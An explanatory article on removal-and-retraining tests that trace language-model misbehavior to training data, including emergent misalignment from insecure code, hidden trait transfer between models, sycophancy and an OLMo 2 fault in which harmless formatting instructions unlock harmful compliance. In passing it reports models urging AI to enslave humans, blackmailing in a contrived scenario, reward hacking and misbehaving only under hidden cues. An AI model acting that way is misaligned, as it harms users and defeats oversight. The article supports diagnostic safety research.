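# Testing a suspected training cause of model misbehavior by removing it and retraining

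## What is a removal-and-retraining test?

A removal-and-retraining test, or removal test for short, is an experiment to check whether part of a language model's training caused a certain behavior. The experimenter deletes or edits that part, retrains the model while keeping everything else the same, and compares how often the behavior appears with and without the change. The suspected part, called the suspect, can be a set of documents, a set of example conversations, a practice task or one component of a reward.

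A finished model carries no record of where its habits came from, so developers have to infer their causes. For example, OpenAI noticed that its ChatGPT models were working goblins and gremlins into their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes this habit to a reward signal used while training one optional personality. Such causal claims about training can be wrong, and the direct way to check one is to remove the suspected cause and retrain the model.

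### The stages of training and their suspects

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data for every stage and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole sequence in *Olmo 3*.

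Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, mostly from web pages and academic papers. The suspected cause at this stage is usually a category of documents, such as texts on dangerous biology. Mid-training then uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen mix. Olmo 3's mix holds 100 billion tokens weighted toward math, code and question answering, and the developers included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. The suspected cause could be one source within that mix, and some of a model's assistant-like habits may already start here. A short extra stage then teaches the model to handle long documents.

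The remaining stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, so the suspected cause is a group of prompts and responses, or sometimes another model that wrote the responses. Researchers who lack the resources to update every weight often use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

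Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, so that the model favors the accepted one. A typical suspected cause of misbehavior is a batch of pairs with swapped labels, for instance pairs where the accepted response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An environment is one such task together with its tools and automatic grader. If the grader has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task (reward hacking), and the environment becomes a suspected cause of misbehavior. The reward is often a sum of several signals, called reward components. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes one that the company added to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, based on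 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered its users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model more flattering, so a suspected cause can be a combination of changes.

Comparing checkpoints can help narrow the search for a cause. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed at successive points in post-training and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Someone looking for the cause of the fall would start with the DPO data. However, this kind of comparison only identifies a training stage, which can contain hundreds of thousands of examples.

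### Correlation and counterfactual

Most suspicions begin with a correlation. In the goblin case, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. That is a strong clue, but it doesn't establish that the models would have mentioned goblins less often without this reward signal. That claim is a counterfactual about a training run that did not take place. People who choose a playful personality might also ask more questions about fantasy games, which could produce the same lopsided figures even if the reward had no effect.

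The usual correlational way to look for a cause in training data is to search for examples that resemble the behavior. But these examples may contribute nothing, because the model may have already learned the behavior at an earlier stage. Data can also cause a behavior it doesn't resemble, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out anything that was not a plain number sequence, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a second experiment, the teacher was a model with broadly harmful tendencies, and the researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers, ones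 that were harmful or hostile to people, about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. The effect requires a teacher and student that started from the same or a closely matched model, but it shows that someone can read a dataset carefully and still miss the cause of a behavior.

Suspected causes usually come from training data attribution, a set of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of many such methods as counterfactual prediction, which means predicting how the trained model would behave if certain examples had been absent. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by deleting one example, retraining, recording the change, and putting the example back before moving on to the next. A dataset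 of 400,000 examples would require 400,000 training runs. Attribution methods instead estimate the effects with less computation and produce an attribution ranking, which lists the training examples in order of their estimated contribution.

Influence functions are the classic method of this kind. They estimate, without retraining, how the model would change if one example received slightly more or less weight in training. The estimate uses gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the weights) and the curvature of the training objective. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reported applying influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. A small fraction of the data typically accounted for most of the influence on an output, but each passage had little influence by itself, which is one reason removal tests tend to delete thousands of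 examples. Large networks do not meet the method's assumptions. Bae and colleagues point out that it assumes training has reached a single best solution and that it cannot distinguish one stage of training from the next.

Other methods compare the network's internal activity as it processes different texts, or use a judge model, a language model with a scoring rubric, to score every example. Each method's ranking is a prediction, which researchers check by retraining. *DATE-LM* (Jiao et al., 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. For one of its tasks, the researchers planted false facts in the training data, such as that an Italian cheese was Canadian. They then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each fact, retrained, and counted how often the model still stated the falsehood.

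### The steps of the test

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran a removal test on a fault that nobody had planted, and their experiment illustrates the order of the steps well.

The test begins by defining the behavior and how to count it. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers took 120 prompts of this form from a collection of real user messages, sampled 100 responses to each, and had a judge model decide which responses complied with the harmful request. They also checked the judge against human labels. This gives a behavior rate, the share of sampled responses to a fixed set of prompts that show the behavior. The rate was 7.63% for the model with full DPO training.

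The next step is to define the suspected cause precisely enough to delete it. The DPO dataset held 378,341 pairs. For each pair, the researchers computed the difference between the network's internal activations on the accepted and rejected responses, then ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the direction of the shift from refusing to complying. They found this direction using 150 separately generated prompts, so the 120 evaluation prompts did not influence which pairs were selected for deletion. The suspected cause was the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs in the ranking.

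Retraining must start from a checkpoint saved before the suspected cause entered training, because that cause has already affected the finished model's weights. Xiao and Aranguri restarted from the SFT checkpoint, where the rate of misbehavior was still close to zero. If the suspected cause is in pretraining, this can mean training from scratch, which takes far longer. Pretraining and the two stages after it accounted for about 47 of the roughly 56 days it took to produce Olmo 3 Think 32B. The need for an earlier checkpoint also limits who can run the test. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because, by their account, no other recent and competitive open model came with the necessary data and checkpoints.

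Then the experimenter deletes the suspect or edits it, and this choice can affect the result. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* examined faults in an SFT-trained version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the responses removed the confusion, while dropping the prompts did not. Xiao and Aranguri swapped the accepted and rejected labels on the suspect pairs, which removes a push toward compliance but also adds a push toward refusal. With 30,000 pairs, swapping brought the rate down to 1.66% and deletion brought it to 2.86%. Some of the extra drop may have nothing to do with the suspect, because swapping the labels on 30,000 randomly chosen pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Deletion is therefore a cleaner test of whether the suspect caused the behavior, even where swapping is better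 at reducing it.

Retraining should repeat the original recipe except for the suspected cause. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which reports an experiment on filtering pretraining data, explains that the researchers could make causal claims because parameter counts and training settings were identical apart from the dataset changes.

Each training condition in the comparison is an arm, and a removal test needs more than two. The baseline arm should itself be a fresh run. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the OLMo 2 work from Goodfire, where Aranguri is a researcher, reports that its baseline was retrained on the unmodified dataset. A comparison with the released model could have picked up differences between the institute's set-up and the researchers' own. A second arm, the random-removal control, deletes the same amount of data at random to check whether any loss of data would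 lower the rate. Random deletion of 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs gave OLMo 2 rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, all fairly near the baseline. Xiao and Aranguri also tested every model on mathematics and instruction following, and checked whether it had begun to refuse safe requests, because a model that has become incompetent or refuses everything would also show less harmful compliance. On these tests, deletion did little damage beyond a small rise in needless refusals. Some experimenters also run an add-back test, putting the suspect into training that lacked it, to help determine whether it is sufficient for the behavior as opposed to necessary.

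What remains is a subtraction. Let *r*(*D*, *s*) stand for the behavior rate of a model trained on the data *D* with the seed *s*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Let *S* be the suspect, and *D* \ *S* the data without it. With *n* runs in each arm, the effect of the suspect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(D, s_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(D \setminus S, s_i)$$

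or in words, the mean behavior rate with the full data minus the mean rate without the suspect. A positive number means that removal made the behavior rarer. For the deletion of 30,000 pairs from OLMo 2's data the figure is 7.63 − 2.86, or 4.77 percentage points, a reduction of about 63%. The same subtraction for 30,000 random pairs gives 0.96 points.

The formula averages over seeds because two models trained on identical data with different seeds will differ somewhat, a variation known as training noise. Xiao and Aranguri report margins of error of around a third of a point, calculated by resampling the 120 prompts. These margins measure how much the rate depends on which prompts were in the set, but not how much it would change if the same arm were trained again.

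### Emergent misalignment as a test bed

Many experiments on removal use a behavior that the researchers produced on purpose, because they then know the true cause and can check whether a method finds it. The most common choice is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. Other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, have the same effect.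 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misbehavior as broad but uneven across evaluation questions, so the measured rate depends a good deal on which questions the experimenter picks.

Betley and colleagues' control arms work much like a removal test by editing. One set of models trained on secure code. Another trained on the same flawed code, but the user in each example explicitly asked for it, say for teaching purposes. Neither set became misaligned in a similar way. Since the second set still trained on the flawed code, "insecure code" is too loose a description of the suspected cause of the broad misbehavior. The researchers hypothesize that the intent the examples imply on the assistant's part is what matters.

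A planted cause is easier to find than a natural one because it sits in one block of data and the experimenter knows its boundaries. Drawing on earlier work, Xiao and Aranguri also worried that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, so they studied a fault that had arisen in ordinary training.

### Training against the behavior

Instead of removing the suspected cause and retraining, a developer can take the quicker option of collecting examples of the fault, writing better responses and training the existing model a little further on them. This may well lower the behavior rate, but it would do so whether or not the diagnosis was right, so the drop is not evidence about the cause. It also leaves the suspected cause in place, where it could affect the next model trained on the same data or with the same reward.

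The cause of a misbehavior can persist after a fix aimed at the symptom, as happened with goblin mentions in OpenAI's models. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in the model then in use. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but its training had begun before OpenAI found the root cause. Mentions rose again, and employees who tested the new model noticed them immediately. To fix the problem in training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data for creature words.

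## What can a removal test prove about a cause?

A removal test shows that the suspect contributed to the behavior if the arms differ only in the suspect, the evaluation measures the behavior, and the behavior rate fell by more than chance would explain. The test's main attraction is that this conclusion follows even if nobody knows how the data changed the model's weights. However, each of the three premises can fail, and showing that the suspect contributed to the behavior is weaker than showing that it was the cause.

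### The premises

It is hard to produce training runs that differ only in the suspected cause. Deleting a tenth of a dataset also shortens training by about a tenth, raises the share of every other kind of example, and changes which examples appear together in training. Any of these changes could affect how often the model misbehaves, and most of the controls in a good removal test are meant to rule them out.

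An evaluation can be imperfect and still give a usable comparison. Suppose a judge model flags a share *t* of the bad responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. If the true behavior rate is *r*, the measured rate *m* is *f* + (*t* − *f*)*r*. Subtracting one arm from the other gives

$$m_1 - m_2 = (t - f)(r_1 - r_2)$$

With *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.05, a true drop of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.5. Error rates that are the same in both arms therefore shrink an effect but can't create one. A false effect can appear when the deletion changes the judge's error rates. If the deleted data had taught the model to write long answers, the retrained model will write shorter ones, and if the judge tends to overlook faults in short answers, the measured rate will fall even if the behavior has not changed.

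In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad advice. They used the model Qwen 3 32B as a judge to score each response from 0 to 9, and counted scores below 3 as misaligned. The scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of a second judge, and slightly different cut-offs gave qualitatively the same results. To account for chance, they trained 12 models per arm, combining four initializations with three orderings of the data. A test requires more runs when the drop in misbehavior is small compared with the training noise.

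Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the model and training recipe tested. Paulo and colleagues found that the bad advice that most influenced one model was often not the most influential for another, so a suspected cause that matters for OLMo may matter much less for Llama.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

People who call something "the cause" of a behavior may mean that it was necessary, so that the behavior would have been absent or rarer without it. They may also mean that it was sufficient, so that it can produce the behavior without any other suspect. A removal test measures necessity. Sufficiency takes an add-back test, which starts from background data *B* that lacks the suspect *S* and has a low behavior rate, and measures

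$$r(B \cup S) - r(B)$$

Both properties are matters of degree and depend on the rest of the training. Number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls were sufficient to make a student model prefer owls in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, but only if the two had started from the same or a closely matched model.

A hypothetical example shows why one test cannot stand in for the other. Suppose a company's model praises hopeless business plans in 40% of test responses. Its fine-tuning data includes customer-service transcripts, where staff never contradict a customer, and role-play dialogues, where one character adores the other. The company trains four arms:

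| Training data | Behavior rate |
|---|---|
| Both sources | 40% |
| Without the transcripts | 38% |
| Without the role-play | 39% |
| Without either | 3% |

Someone who ran only the single removals would see drops of 2 points and 1 point, which training noise could easily produce, and would wrongly conclude that neither source contributes to the misbehavior. The sources are redundant, since either one alone is enough to keep the rate near 40%. Removing one therefore has little effect while the other remains. Removing the transcripts lowers the rate by 2 points when the role-play is present and by 36 points when it is absent.

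Averaging a source's effect over the possible orders of removal gives a single figure for that source, called the Shapley value in game theory. The value is 19 points for the transcripts and 18 for the role-play, which add up to the full 37-point drop.

The arm without the role-play is also an add-back arm for the transcripts. Adding them raises the rate from 3%, in the arm with neither source, to 39%. In this example the company already suspected both sources. If it had suspected only the transcripts, it could still have run an add-back test by mixing them into a different dataset known to give a low rate. Finding the redundancy by removal alone would have meant trying combinations of sources, and ten candidate sources have 1,024 possible combinations.

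Redundancy also occurs in real experiments. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and measured a misalignment rate of about 45%. Deleting a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Training on a random 5% alone, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. All of the data was bad advice, and a small part of it was enough to produce the misalignment, so deleting a random fifth left more than enough.

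Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the same thing for individual texts. They trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records, and compared the models' error (the training loss) on a record when it was in the training data and when it was not. Including a unique record reduced the error by 1.410 on average, while including a record with four near-copies in the dataset reduced it by only 0.495. Yet the models reproduced the answers in the records with near-copies much more closely, with an average score of 0.363 on a measure of overlap with the original text, against 0.070 for unique records. Measuring influence by single removals therefore made the texts that the models had memorized best look the least important.

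One response to redundancy is to delete more broadly. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers tried to stop models from learning certain facts during pretraining. They first removed the places where a fact's two linked terms appeared together. This reduced learning, but accuracy remained between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. They suggest that the models may have drawn on earlier batches of data or on chains of statements across several documents. The learning stopped only when they removed occurrences of the terms more generally. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result in Persian, where the model still got many of the facts right after the researchers deleted the sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact.

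Broad deletion could also hide a real effect, because a large block may contain examples that suppress the behavior as well as examples that cause it. When Paulo and colleagues deleted the 20% of the bad career advice with the least estimated influence, the misalignment rate rose from about 45% to almost 55%. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) worked with Tülu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They deleted the 20% whose gradients most closely matched those of unsafe responses. Compared with training on the full dataset, this lowered the success rate of an automated attack, which tries to make the model comply with harmful requests, by up to 22%. A much larger deletion might also have removed examples that help a model resist, cancelling some of the gain, so it makes sense to test deletions of several sizes.

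Causes can also depend on each other. Suppose the model flatters users only if it trains on both the transcripts and the role-play. Removing either one then brings the rate down to 3%, and adding only one to clean data has no effect, so each source is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who ran a removal test on each source would attribute the full 37 points to both, for a total of 74, even though the behavior rose by only 37. The flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI tentatively blamed on a combination of changes, could be an example.

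### Drops that have another explanation

A removal test can miss a real cause if something else in training is enough to produce the behavior. It can also make a suspected cause look responsible when it isn't, if the behavior rate falls because of some other change that came with the deletion.

The most basic possibility is that deleting the same amount of any data might have had the same effect. A random-removal control can check this. *MM-DataLoop* (2026) used one with a model trained on images and text, measuring benchmark scores instead of a behavior rate. The researchers deleted 9,967 science questions that an automatic verifier had flagged, and the model's average score rose by 0.49 points. Three random deletions of the same size raised the score by 0.28 points on average, so more than half of the apparent benefit came with random deletion too. The best random run scored 62.93, almost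 the same as the 62.95 from the targeted deletion.

A random sample may still be a poor match for the suspect examples. If they are all long conversations about code, deleting them shrinks code's share of the dataset, while deleting examples at random leaves that share about the same. A stricter control would delete other long conversations about code.

Removing data also reduces the number of training steps, unless the experimenter repeats some of the remaining data. Paulo and colleagues used batches of 16, so deleting 20% of their data cut training from about 369 steps to 295. When they repeated examples to restore the full number of steps, the results hardly changed. The number of steps mattered much more in the runs with the least data. A single pass through 1% of the data is 59 examples, or about four steps, which was not enough to cause much misalignment. When they repeated the most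 influential 1% for the full length of training, most of the misalignment came back. Repeating the least influential 1% barely raised the rate, so the effect of the extra steps depended on which examples of bad advice were repeated.

A retrained model may also misbehave less because it is less capable in general. Experimenters usually check this with standard benchmarks. EleutherAI used four on the models it trained on filtered pretraining data. The best filters lowered scores on a test of hazardous biology knowledge to nearly the level of guessing, without a notable loss of unrelated knowledge.

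General benchmarks can miss a weakness closer to the behavior. Paulo and colleagues found that models trained only on the least influential 20% of the bad advice also learned the narrow task less thoroughly. They gave bad advice in the original domain slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on all of it. Some of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore reflect how well the models learned to give bad advice.

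It also helps to measure behaviors that the suspected cause should not affect. *Rewriting History* used as a control group all the facts it had not targeted. The company with the flattering model could check how often the model uses bullet points or refuses safe requests. If removing the transcripts changed a dozen unrelated behaviors as much as it changed the flattery, the transcripts would look more like a broad influence on the model than a specific cause of flattery.

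None of these controls can show which feature of the deleted data was responsible. The examples in a deleted block share a topic, a format and often an author, so deletion removes all of these features at once. The suspected feature may only have appeared alongside the real cause. The best control for this is a minimal edit, which keeps every example and changes only the suspected feature.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined why models trained on Tülu 3 tended to add "I hope it is correct" when answering two-part math questions. The researchers made a minimal edit, deleting only the phrase from the math examples that contained it, because deleting whole examples would also have removed their topic and format. Models trained on the edited data never used the phrase. The researchers also varied the number of examples with and without the phrase, and the rate at which the models used it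 changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison, because a rival explanation would have to account for the whole pattern.

### The insecure-code control

In one control from their work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's responses and changed only the user's messages, so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The new requests varied in wording and gave a range of legitimate purposes, such as teaching. If the code alone were the cause, this edit should have made no difference. The secure-code control kept the original requests and replaced the code.

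In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, training six or seven models on each control dataset. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, as in the original experiment. The user's request prevented nearly all of the broad misbehavior that these questions can detect.

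In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with the educational requests still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data. The models still learned the narrow task, but the requests changed how much their behavior generalized beyond it. Tan and colleagues see this as a form of inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it when the instruction is absent.

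However, some misalignment remained. Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions inside a message that resembled the edited training data, with a user who was preparing class materials and had only legitimate purposes. With this wording, the GPT-4.1 models trained on requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and much more often on some questions. One model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. The models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the classroom message alone could not have caused the misalignment. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

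These results suggest that the insecure code was necessary for misalignment, since training on secure code produced almost none, with or without the classroom message. But the insecure code was not sufficient to make the models misbehave in ordinary conversation. That also depended on the users in the training data not having asked for insecure code. Training GPT-4.1 on requested insecure code still caused some misbehavior on prompts that resembled the training data.

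### A correct diagnosis and a working fix

Whether the diagnosis is correct and whether removal fixes the problem are separate questions, so a test can end in four ways.

For the phrase "I hope it is correct", the diagnosis was right and removal worked. But when a behavior has redundant sources, removal can fail even if the diagnosis is right. Paulo and colleagues deleted a random fifth of their bad advice, all of it of a kind that causes misalignment, and the remaining examples were enough to sustain the misalignment.

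Removal can also work when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a developer believes that any training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, and deletes all such code from a dataset like the original one. The misalignment should disappear, which would seem to confirm the belief. But the educational control shows that the belief is too general, and a developer who acted on it might discard useful security course material.

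In the remaining case, the diagnosis is wrong and removal fails. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* found that the natural strategy of filtering out SFT responses that visibly have an undesirable property often worked poorly. The researchers studied two faults in a version of Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario, and traced most of the problem to the teacher model that had written the training responses. The visibly bad responses were therefore not the main cause, and the researchers were surprised by how the faults had passed to the new model.

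If the rate of misbehavior stays about the same after removal, the diagnosis may be wrong, or it may be right but redundant, meaning another cause is enough to produce the behavior. A removal test alone does not distinguish the two. Failed removals are common. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the data blamed for broad behaviors often did worse than removing data at random. An add-back test can help after a failed removal. If adding the suspect to clean training produces the behavior, redundancy becomes a likely explanation. When removal succeeds, a minimal edit that changes only the suspected feature can help establish whether that feature or something else in the deleted block was responsible.

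How much a wrong explanation matters after a successful removal depends on what the developer wants. If they only want to release one improved model, it may be enough that the behavior has become rare. But if they are about to collect new data, they need to know which feature to avoid, and a wrong explanation could lead them to repeat the mistake.

### Behavior outside the tests

A behavior rate only describes the prompts in the evaluation, so a low rate can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of unrequested insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to format answers as a Python string. The rate rose to 25.0% for the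 models trained on 90% insecure code and to 22.3% for those trained on 20%.

If an experimenter ran a removal test on the mixture with 20% insecure code and used only the standard questions, the rate would be close to zero with or without the insecure code. The experimenter would conclude that the code was harmless. A developer who deleted most of the insecure code from a larger dataset, but missed enough to leave a mixture like this one, could make a related mistake and believe that the problem had been solved.

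The prompts that reveal the behavior can look harmless. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Position* (2026) argues that testing the model's outputs cannot by itself establish that the influence is gone, because it may persist as a general skill, a response to some trigger, or knowledge that returns after a little more training. Retraining without the suspected data avoids part of this problem, since the new model never learns from that data. But the model can still learn the same behavior from other data and show it only in situations that the evaluation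 does not cover.

Someone running a removal test knows what the suspected cause looks like, so they can write extra evaluation prompts that share its topic, format or wording and try them on every arm. This makes them more likely to notice an effect of the suspected cause that ordinary questions miss. This approach helps much less with a redundant source that nobody has identified. As Dubiński and colleagues point out, people who do not know which training data is misaligned are unlikely to guess the cues that bring out the behavior.

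## When has removing suspect data made the behavior go away?

Removing suspect data has worked best on narrow faults whose bad examples a person could recognize. The clearest case is a fault that Xiao and Aranguri studied in OLMo 2 7B, because it arose in ordinary training and they followed it from discovery to retraining. The model refused harmful requests on their own but complied with some of them when the user added a harmless instruction about length or style, so a safety evaluation made up of plain harmful requests would have missed the fault.

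### How the fault came to light

In a later write-up for Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri say they first noticed the fault among prompts that shared a very specific format in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They also developed a way to search for such changes without knowing what to look for. They take random samples of user prompts and training pairs, measure how closely each pair's training signal matches the model's change in behavior on each prompt, and group the prompts and pairs with similar patterns.

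Some of the groups were harmless, such as one reflecting the model's use of bold text, which became about six times as frequent after DPO. Another group linked harmful requests that only the DPO model answered to preference pairs in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Only some of the requests in this group included a formatting instruction, and the researchers do not claim that the grouping alone would have revealed the cue.

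An automated process produced the bad pairs. The Allen Institute had drawn responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. When GPT-4o gave its top grade to a response that complied with a harmful request, and the random choice was a refusal, the pair trained OLMo 2 to comply. Other pairs in the same dataset trained it to refuse.

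### From the behavior to a list of suspects

The researchers needed a numerical description of the fault to rank the pairs. They had xAI's Grok write 8,000 harmful requests and sampled responses from the SFT and DPO models, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful responses only from the DPO model and only with the instruction.

For each of these requests, they took a harmful response from the DPO model and a harmless one from the SFT model. They ran both through the SFT model, averaged its layer 20 activations over the words of each response, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They then averaged the 150 differences to get a single direction, *v*.

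They then tested whether *v* captured this particular fault or harmfulness in general by adding twice *v* to the SFT model's activations. This raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction but had minimal effect on requests without one, whereas a general harmfulness direction would have affected both.

Each training pair *d* has a direction of its own, *v_d*, which is the average activation on the accepted response minus the average on the rejected one. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

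$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the fault, and a negative score means it pushes the opposite way. The five highest-scoring pairs all involved requests for crude, explicit or mocking writing, and in each pair the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused.

### What deletion and swapping did

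The researchers compared this ranking with two others. One ranked pairs by gradient similarity, and the other by a judge model's score of how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. For each ranking, they deleted the top pairs or swapped their labels, then repeated DPO. GPT-5-mini scored each model's 12,000 responses from 0 to 100, and those above 50 counted as harmful. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini's classification on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

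The baseline rate was 7.63%. The table gives the rate of harmful responses, in percent, after each change.

| Change | How the pairs were chosen | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Activation direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Deletion | Gradient similarity | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Deletion | Judge's toxicity scores | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Deletion | At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
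| Swapping | Activation direction | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Swapping | Gradient similarity | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Swapping | Judge's toxicity scores | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Swapping | At random | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

All nine targeted deletions reduced the rate of the fault more than random deletion of the same size, which is good evidence that the deleted pairs contributed to it. Deleting the judge's top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the dataset, cut the rate by more than half, and deleting ten times as many did not reduce it further.

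Ranking by activation direction was the weakest of the three methods at 3,000 pairs and the strongest at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri hypothesize that gradient similarity measures a local sensitivity that becomes noisy further down the ranking, while activations track meaning more consistently. The random deletions alone differ by 1.5 points, so the smaller gaps between methods may be due to chance.

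With the 30,000 pairs closest to the activation direction deleted, the model scored 72.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.5% for the baseline. It refused 9.2% of safe requests, up from 6.8%, though the margins of error overlap. Swapping the same pairs had larger side effects, lowering the GSM8K score to 68.2% and raising refusals of safe requests to 11.2%.

### Why swapping is not just a stronger deletion

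Swapping the pairs also teaches the model the opposite behavior, which alone could lower the behavior rate even if the original pairs had no effect.

The DPO objective shows how much larger a change swapping is than deletion. Let *m* measure how much more the model favors the accepted response over the rejected one than it did at the start of training. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$$

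where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Swapping the responses changes the loss to ℓ(−*m*). At the start of training *m* is 0, where the slope of the loss is −½ for the original pair and +½ for the swapped one. Deleting the pair takes the slope from −½ to 0. Swapping takes it from −½ to +½, so at first it changes the training signal twice as much.

This also helps explain why swapping random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96%. The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset. Reversing them cancels, on average, the effect of another 8%, which leaves about 84% of the original training signal for everything DPO teaches. The model therefore ends up somewhat closer to the SFT checkpoint, which hardly ever complied. Two of the capability results fit this account. DPO had raised GSM8K from 53.8% to 72.5%, and random swapping lowered it to 68.5%. DPO had also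 lowered refusals of safe requests from 14.4% to 6.8%, and random swapping raised them to 10.8%. The instruction-following score doesn't fit, because DPO had raised it and random swapping raised it slightly further.

The loss of mathematical ability therefore has little to do with which pairs were swapped. Swapping random pairs also produced almost half of the drop in the rate from 7.63% to 1.66%, so the whole drop cannot count as evidence against the suspect pairs. Compared with its own random control, swapping the suspect pairs lowered the rate by 3.30 percentage points, slightly less than the 3.81 points for deleting them.

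Swapping worked poorly at smaller sizes. With 12,000 pairs from the activation ranking, the rate was 6.33%, higher than the 5.16% for random pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of correctly labeled pairs is needed to overcome the noise. But this doesn't easily explain why random pairs did better, since few of them had wrong labels to correct.

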